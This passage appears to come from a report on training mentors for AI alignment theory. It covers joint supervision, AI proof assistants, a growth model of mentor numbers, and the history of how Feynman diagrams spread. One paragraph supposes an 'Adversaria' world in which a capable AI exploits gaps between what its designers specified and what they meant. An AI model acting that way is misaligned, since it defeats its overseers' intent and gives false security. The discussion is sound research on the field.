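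Irving answered part of this objection in a 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and colleagues at AISI wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. They argue that every science progresses through simplified models that are wrong in useful ways. People have spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches, so someone who tries a new one has a fair chance of finding something. Their example is public-key cryptography, which rests on a few ideas, chiefly that some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. They recommend writing alignment problems in the language of each discipline and stating what each formal version captures and misses.

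This argument supports recruiting for alignment in general better than it supports recruiting for agent foundations. A complexity theorist who improves debate does useful work but still cannot tell a fellow whether a definition of an agent is worth keeping. Someone who understands the original problem also has to write down what each formal version leaves out, and that will probably be one of the few senior theorists. Writing it down at least lets them reach hundreds of mathematicians, instead of the one or two they could reach in a meeting.

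The harm from a slightly wrong definition depends on how hard alignment is. Irving described two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", a capable AI finds and exploits any gap between what its designers specified and what they meant, so a theorem about the wrong definition gives false security. In "Basinland", training that starts close enough to good behaviour tends to move closer still, and several imperfect methods can make up for each other's faults. Nobody knows which description is more accurate. A programme whose leaders worry about Adversaria has more reason to insist that a senior theorist review the definitions.

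### Joint supervision on one problem

A fellow could have two mentors, a mathematician for the technical work and an alignment theorist for the definitions. One open problem in Levine's invitation shows how this might work. The problem is to find how many experiments an observer needs to discover what an agent believes about the world from its choices. It starts from a theorem by Richens and Everitt, who proved that if an agent chooses well under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, its choices almost always determine an approximate causal model of those surroundings, provided the observer knows what the agent wants.

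Levine explains the method with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. The numbers here are invented. Treatment B cures half of all patients. Treatment A cures nobody when a hidden variable is 0, and an unknown share p of patients when it is 1. The experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α and tells the agent α but not the variable's value. Treatment A then has an expected cure rate of αp, so an optimal agent switches from B to A when αp = 0.5. If the agent switches at α = 0.625, it is acting as if p were 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

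This calculation assumes perfect choices. The open problem allows the agent some error, and the observer sees only one choice at a time. Suppose that at every α the agent's expected cure rate is within 1 percentage point of the best available. Wherever the treatments differ by at least 4 points, it can then pick the worse one at most a quarter of the time. The mathematician might suggest a simple procedure:

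1. Start with α = 0.5 and ask the agent to choose 37 times. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the majority choice is correct with probability of at least 99 per cent if the treatments differ by 4 points or more.
2. If the majority is for B, try a higher α, and if it is for A, try a lower one, halving the remaining range each time.
3. Stop after seven rounds, or 259 questions, when the range is less than 0.01 wide.

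If the search ends near 0.625, the observer can conclude that p is between roughly 0.73 and 0.87, with at most a 7 per cent chance that one of the rounds was misleading. More questions would narrow the range but never reduce it to a single value, because an agent that may lose 1 point can change treatments slightly early or late. A good statistician could supervise this work without having heard of alignment. The fellow could then try to reduce the number of questions, or extend the method to cases with more unknowns and an unknown causal structure.

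The alignment theorist would probably question the assumption that the observer knows what the agent wants. An agent that thinks treatment A cures everybody when the variable is 1, but values a cure by A only 80 per cent as much because of side effects, also changes its choice at α = 0.625. It makes the same choice as the first agent at every α, so no number of questions can distinguish the two. As Levine notes, nobody can recover both an agent's goals and its beliefs from behaviour alone without further assumptions. Observers usually face this problem with an AI whose goals are in doubt.

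The objection would change the project. Suppose the observer knows only that the agent values a cure by A at between 80 and 100 per cent of a cure by B. Even if the agent chose perfectly, p could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. That is wider than the range left by 259 noisy answers, so the fellow would learn more by studying how to limit the possible goals than by improving the sampling. The theorist might also point out that the agent in this theorem makes a single decision that doesn't alter the variables behind its score. A later theorem by Richens and colleagues, which Santiago Cifuentes extended at Dovetail, covers agents that pursue goals over many steps and may be a better place to start.

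The mathematician could meet the fellow for 2 hours a week, while the theorist spent 2 hours at the start and an hour in each of weeks three, six and nine. The theorist would then give 5 hours over ten weeks instead of 20, and could help four fellows in the time that one now takes. These hours are guesses and don't include the theorist's reading time.

Joint supervision could fail if the mathematician wants to finish the theorem and the theorist wants to abandon it, because the fellow would have to choose between two people whose references matter. The mentors could avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing beforehand who decides when to change the central definition. The Fields postdocs have mentors of both kinds, and AISI's grantees have something similar, so there may soon be evidence of how well joint supervision works.

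### Careers in other subjects

A mathematician who learns enough about alignment to mentor others may still go back to mathematics. Universities have traditionally hired and promoted mathematicians for their theorems, so a postdoc who spends two years on alignment takes a risk. PIBBSS found that other commitments could reduce the time its fellows gave to their projects, and decided to be more careful about admitting people with conflicting incentives.

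Irregular funding increases the risk. When UK AISI announced its 60 grants, it planned to open applications for another round that summer. It later said a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it still expected to run other academic grant schemes. A professor can hardly promise a doctoral student several years of alignment research based on a single grant.

These problems are smaller for professors with permanent posts, who can supervise one student on alignment without giving up anything else. Departments may also change what they reward. Harvard CMSA recommended new incentives because AI is changing the relative value of different kinds of mathematical work, and asked funders to prioritize students and young researchers. It also warned that the transition may temporarily increase the burden on faculty, which would leave them less time to learn a new subject. Some mathematicians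 are moving anyway, including Tsimerman, who took leave from the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI. That helps alignment, but a professor who leaves for a company may be less available to supervise students.

### AI systems as technical assistants

AI systems can now do some of the work for which programmes recruit mathematicians. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 major mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day of another famous conjecture, that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity that resembles the easily computed determinant (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*,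 2026). A fellow who can state a conjecture precisely may now get a proof or a counterexample from an AI system without taking up a mentor's time.

AI has also found an error in agent foundations. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs below a certain length, and used it to show when two such programs will cooperate. In July 2026, Levine asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check a list of open problems, and it found a gap in Critch's published proof and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of it in Lean. The gap had been in print for seven years, so a fellow may get a more careful check from a good AI model than from a busy senior theorist.

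The list that Sol was checking was also written by an AI model, Claude Fable, which had produced about 200 pages of open problems in one night. Levine had Sol check whether each problem was really open, clearly stated and plausibly relevant to safety, and used those that passed to start a public collection. Finding a problem to work on is therefore no longer difficult, but a fellow still has to choose one from hundreds of plausible options, and a second model's rating of a problem as plausibly relevant is weak evidence that it matters.

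AI can both write proofs and explain them, at least to somebody who knows what to ask. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. According to Aaronson, she asked a model to state precisely what one part of the construction achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. A beginner might not have known to ask about that part. Moshkovitz imagined a future in which mathematics is wonderful for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI can help check those ideas and carry them out.

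A proof can be correct without proving what the researcher intended. In Levine's example, a tool returns a valid formal proof of a weaker inequality than the mathematician had in mind. In the treatment problem, an AI could find the smallest possible number of questions and Lean could confirm the answer, but neither step would reveal that the result depended mostly on the observer's knowledge of the agent's goals. A model might well raise this objection if the fellow asked it to criticize the assumptions. The fellow would then have to judge whether the objection was serious enough to change the project.

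### Whether AI can judge open-ended work

AI systems working on the major conjectures had an exact target that mathematicians already considered important. Fellows in agent foundations rarely have such a target, and an AI helping them cannot rely on a proof checker to detect a wrong definition.

Much of agent foundations is mathematics, and AI is now extremely good at mathematics. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used what Moshkovitz called a completely new and bizarre code, so AI can invent useful concepts when it has a fixed goal. Such proofs do not show whether it can recognise when the field has chosen the wrong goal.

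AI can also explain its reasoning badly. In messages that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz complained that the paper relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not rule out doing so, and that its citations were often irrelevant. She knew the subject well enough to notice these problems, but a fellow who gets a similar argument about a definition, with no formal proof behind it, may not know what is missing.

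The proofs also do not show whether AI feedback makes a newcomer a better researcher. A programme could study this by giving all its fellows the same AI tools and randomly assigning them to meet a mentor weekly or fortnightly. If theorists who did not know which group each fellow was in later judged the two groups' definitions equally good, AI would have replaced about half of the meetings without obvious harm.

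### What AI does to the value of a mentor's time

Experienced people seem to get more out of AI than beginners do. In interviews MATS conducted in late 2025, employers said that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed and tell the AI how to fix it, while junior engineers often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste. These were impressions about software, but a beginner in theoretical work could just as easily build on a poor definition, without a program crash to reveal the mistake.

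AFFINE's organisers made a similar prediction about theory in mid-2026. They expected AI to improve fastest at clearly stated questions whose answers can be reliably checked, so progress would come to depend on people who can find and frame the right questions. They added that it is hard to evaluate intellectual work you could not do yourself. Their seminar trains people to frame questions, which gave them an interest in this prediction, but the proofs of the following autumn fit it well.

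If AI handles the technical checking, each mentor could guide more fellows. A mentor who has 8 hours a week, and spends an hour with each fellow and 2 hours following each project, has time for two fellows. If AI cut the 2 hours to 1, the mentor would have time for four. The saving depends on how much of those 2 hours the mentor now spends checking proofs. A mentor who spends most of them thinking about definitions will gain much less.

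AI could also make senior theorists less willing to take fellows. Demski, quoted by AFFINE's organisers, felt that a recent Claude model had passed a tipping point that let him keep making progress. A theorist who can have AI prove a lemma overnight needs a fellow less for that work, and gives up more research by spending an afternoon with one. Theorists' willingness to take on newcomers would then depend more on wanting to train successors, or on a programme paying for their time. Fellows would also lose some of the easier technical problems on which beginners have traditionally learned, and would need to practise judging definitions much earlier.

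## A model of how fast the number of mentors can grow

AI tools and outside mathematicians can help today's fellows, but the number of mentors grows only if new ones arrive faster than existing ones leave. This section uses a small model to compare responses to the shortage. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, and some of its numbers are invented.

### The condition for growth

Let S(t) be the number of mentors in year t. Each mentor takes c new fellows a year. A share p of those fellows become mentors, which takes L years. A share d of mentors leave each year, and R mentors a year arrive from other fields. Then:

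S(t + 1) = (1 − d) × S(t) + c × p × S(t − L) + R

The first term counts the mentors who stay, and the second counts former fellows who are now ready to mentor.

Suppose nobody comes from outside, so R is 0. If S is constant, d × S mentors leave each year and c × p × S arrive, so the two flows balance when cp = d. For steady growth, let g be the factor by which S increases each year. Putting this into the equation gives g = (1 − d) + cp/g^L. If cp is larger than d, the right side is larger than the left at g = 1. As g rises, the left side rises and the right falls, so they meet at a value of g above 1. The number of mentors therefore grows only if cp exceeds d. The delay L affects how fast it grows, but not whether it does.

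A mentor stays for 1/d years on average and trains c/d fellows in that time, of whom cp/d become mentors. The condition for the field to grow is therefore that each mentor produces more than one successor on average.

### Eight mentors with two fellows each

This example uses S = 8, the top of the estimated range for senior theorists available to mentor, and c = 2, the low end of what Dovetail planned. The values of p and d, both 0.1, are guesses. With these values, each mentor stays ten years, trains 20 fellows and produces two successors.

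In the long run, the number of mentors grows by about 5 per cent a year if L is 5, doubling in roughly 13 years, and by about 7 per cent a year if L is 2, doubling in roughly 10 years. Technical AI safety as a whole is growing at an estimated 21 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in less than four years.

The first few years could be much worse if no earlier fellows are maturing. The eight mentors would then fall to 8 × 0.9^5, or about 4.7, after five years. The first graduates would arrive at that point, but the number would not return to eight until year ten. This is too pessimistic for 2026, because a few people who trained earlier are probably close to ready. But it shows how long the effects of a gap in training can last, which matters for agent foundations because the field lost most of its younger MIRI researchers to other work.

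### What each response changes

Exercises such as Wentworth's may lower L. The example's values for L, 5 and 2, come from his estimates of how long newcomers need without his course and with it. Peer teaching may raise c by leaving each mentor with less to explain. Programmes that recruit mathematicians add to R. The table starts from the example with L = 5 and no earlier fellows maturing, then changes one thing at a time.

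| Change | Mentors in year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Long-run growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5% |
| L falls to 2 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 12.3 | 7% |
| c doubles to 4 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 13.3 | 12% |
| c doubles but p halves | 6.5 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5% |
| d halves to 0.05 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 11.3 | 8% |
| One outside recruit a year | 8.4 | 8.8 | 16.2 | 5% |

Doubling c does not raise growth if p halves, because only their product enters the equation, but p may fall by less than half. If doubling c cut p by 35 per cent, about the gap Xing and colleagues found between large and small research groups, long-run growth would be about 8 per cent instead of 12. Shared projects, another way to raise c, might also lengthen L. Wentworth suspects that people absorbed in the technical details of one approach mature more slowly than those who argue with people who hold very different views.

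In a field of eight mentors, one outside recruit a year at first adds 12.5 per cent, more than replacing the 10 per cent who leave. This effect shrinks as the field grows, so with 16 mentors the same recruit adds only 6 per cent. But outside recruits can sustain a field that doesn't train enough mentors to replace those who leave. When cp is less than d, the number of mentors settles at R/(d − cp), which is about 17 with p = 0.02 and one recruit a year.

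The table overstates the benefit of recruitment because it assumes that a newcomer from mathematics can mentor immediately. Wentworth's earlier work on related problems shortened his own preparation but did not remove the need for it, so even a well-prepared outsider might need another year or two before mentoring. Finding one suitable person every year may also be much harder than running a course of exercises.

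None of the main responses aims to reduce d, although keeping existing mentors helps from the first year. When a theorist leaves because a grant has run out, the field loses both their research and the successors they would have trained. Paying such people for longer is probably the simplest change in the table. Halving departures would increase long-run growth slightly more than cutting L from five years to two.

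### How many fellows become mentors

The value of p is the least certain. If c and d are as in the example, p determines whether the field shrinks, grows slowly or keeps up with the rest of AI safety.

| Share of fellows who become mentors | Long-run growth if L = 5 | Long-run growth if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −5% | −6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 12% | 18% |
| 40% | 21% | 34% |

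If fewer than one fellow in twenty becomes a mentor, the field shrinks without outside recruits, however good its exercises are. To match the 21 per cent growth of technical AI safety, about 40 per cent of fellows would have to become mentors if training took five years, or 23 per cent if it took two. The break-even share rises if more mentors leave. If a fifth left each year (d = 0.2), one fellow in ten would have to become a mentor (p = 0.1) just to keep the number of mentors steady.

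MATS has by far the most former fellows, but its published figures do not include the share who now mentor. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 78 per cent of 72 respondents were working on alignment, more than a third of them independently. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80 per cent of 446 alumni work in AI safety and around 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The share of founders is the closer proxy for the share who mentor, since founders have to direct other people's work. But most of these founders do not work in agent foundations, and many good mentors never start an organisation.

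In agent foundations itself, Harwood was one of four fellows in Dovetail's first cohort and became a mentor there within about two years. That gives a p of 25 per cent, but with only four people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from below 1 per cent to about 81 per cent, which is consistent with anything from steady decline to extremely fast growth in the number of mentors. Dovetail also needed a second mentor at the time, and may not need another for later cohorts.

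University careers provide a larger sample. According to *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (2013), an American engineering professor trains 7.8 PhDs over a career, but only one of them can take over the professor's post, so in a steady state only 12.8 per cent of graduates can get academic positions. The number of vacancies sets this limit, not the graduates' ability. Still, these graduates have had years of doctoral training, so 10 per cent looks optimistic for people who have had ten weeks, unless many of them find further training.

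Selection might raise p. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair noticed two groups of applicants, those who were already comfortable with agent foundations and those who seemed to apply to anything related to AI. The first group may be more likely to stay, though a programme that took only them would miss outsiders with different ideas.

Waiting for better data will not settle the question soon. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a p of 10 per cent from a p of 5 per cent, someone would have to follow about 185 fellows until they either became mentors or gave up. Eight mentors with two fellows each take 16 a year, so training that many would take more than eleven years. MATS could already ask its existing alumni whether they mentor anyone and in what subject, which would at least give a figure for the wider field.

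### How Feynman diagrams spread

Theoretical physics once faced a similar problem and solved it very quickly. In 1948 Richard Feynman introduced simple line drawings for organising long calculations about how particles interact. Almost nobody at his first presentation could follow the method. It spread anyway, mostly through Freeman Dyson, a young theorist who had spent months talking with Feynman, according to the historian David Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005).

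In autumn 1948 Dyson joined 11 other junior theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They shared a single office for much of the term, and Dyson taught the others to use Feynman diagrams and organised joint calculations. They soon left for teaching jobs and trained their own students. By the end of 1954, 114 authors had used the diagrams in the main American physics journal, and most had learned from Dyson or somebody he had trained. Written instructions were not enough to learn the method. One of the Princeton group advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change topic or drop out because nobody nearby could teach it.

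*The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) fits epidemic models to the number of authors using Feynman diagrams in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. One of these includes a training period and closely resembles the mentor model. Each user passes the method to β people a year while newcomers are plentiful, trainees finish at a rate ε, and people leave at a rate μ. The average user then produces (β/μ) × ε/(ε + μ) new users over a career. β corresponds to c, μ to d, and ε/(ε + μ), the share who finish training before leaving, to p, so the formula is again cp/d.

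For the United States, the best fit has each user teaching about one person a year, half as many as in the example. But training takes about four years, 91 per cent of trainees finish, and only 2.5 per cent of people leave each year. Each user therefore produces about 38 others, compared with two per mentor in the example. With these values, the number of mentors in the model would grow by about 30 per cent a year. Bettencourt and colleagues attributed the diagrams' success mainly to how long people kept using them, not to an unusually high rate of contact.

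The figure of 38 is not reliable. Other versions of the model gave 12 and 18 for the same data, and six years of records are too few to show how long careers last. The 2.5 per cent was also the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. For Japan and the Soviet Union, the version with a training period implied that training took only five to eight months, which Bettencourt and colleagues knew was too short for graduate students. They also counted people who used the diagrams in print, which is easier than supervising others. The comparison is better evidence of which terms matter than of how large they are.

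It suggests that p and d should be bigger concerns for agent foundations than c. Dyson's trainees had teaching posts available to them, at a time when the American government was spending more than ten times as much on physics as before the war. A fellow who becomes a capable theorist today has few such posts to go to. Feynman and Dyson had both moved to other subjects by about 1953, but by then the people they had taught were teaching others. MIRI's group broke up before most of its younger members were doing the same.

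Physics students could also find out whether their calculations were right, an advantage that funding can't provide. Dyson had written down rules for the diagrams, and two of his trainees used them to calculate a property of the electron. Their result matched experiment extremely well. Without such a test, a theorist in agent foundations probably cannot train 11 people in a few months, even if they all share an office.

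The history of Feynman diagrams suggests that senior outsiders may be hard to recruit. More than 80 per cent of the authors who used the diagrams were graduate students or postdocs when they began, and Kaiser found that older physicists "simply did not 're-tool'". The professors who join alignment programmes have volunteered to change subject, but postdocs such as those at the Fields Institute may be a better source of R.

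### What the model leaves out

The model ignores differences in mentor quality. A programme could raise p by letting weaker people supervise, and the equation would show faster growth even if the new mentors passed on mistakes. Waldinger's results on German mathematicians make this a serious omission.

In so small a field, the number of new mentors can also differ from the average by chance. If there are 16 fellows each year and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a mentor, nearly one year in five will produce no mentors. Several mentors can also lose their posts at once when one organisation changes its plans, as happened when MIRI ended its agent foundations work in 2024.

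A third omission is disagreement between research agendas. In physics, Lev Landau refused to allow discussion of the diagrams at his Moscow seminar and told an interested student that it would be "immoral" to follow such fashions. When Bettencourt and colleagues added sceptics who also recruit newcomers to their model, they found that a large enough group of sceptics stops an idea from spreading, just as vaccination stops a disease. In a simple version of that model, two rival camps cannot coexist for ever, and the one that recruits faster eventually wins, whether or not it is right. Experimental safety research competes with agent foundations for many of the same people, and the agendas within agent foundations compete with each other. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), a review of such models, describes one that follows several subfields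 at once and lets researchers move between them.

Finally, the model assumes there is time to train new mentors. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts of powerful AI slightly earlier. A fellow who starts in January 2027 would not be ready to mentor until 2029 if L is 2, or until 2032 if L is 5. If AI systems can replace human researchers before then, only keeping existing mentors and recruiting outsiders can affect the number of mentors in time. The case for training new ones would then depend on a slowdown in AI development or on the research fellows do while they learn.
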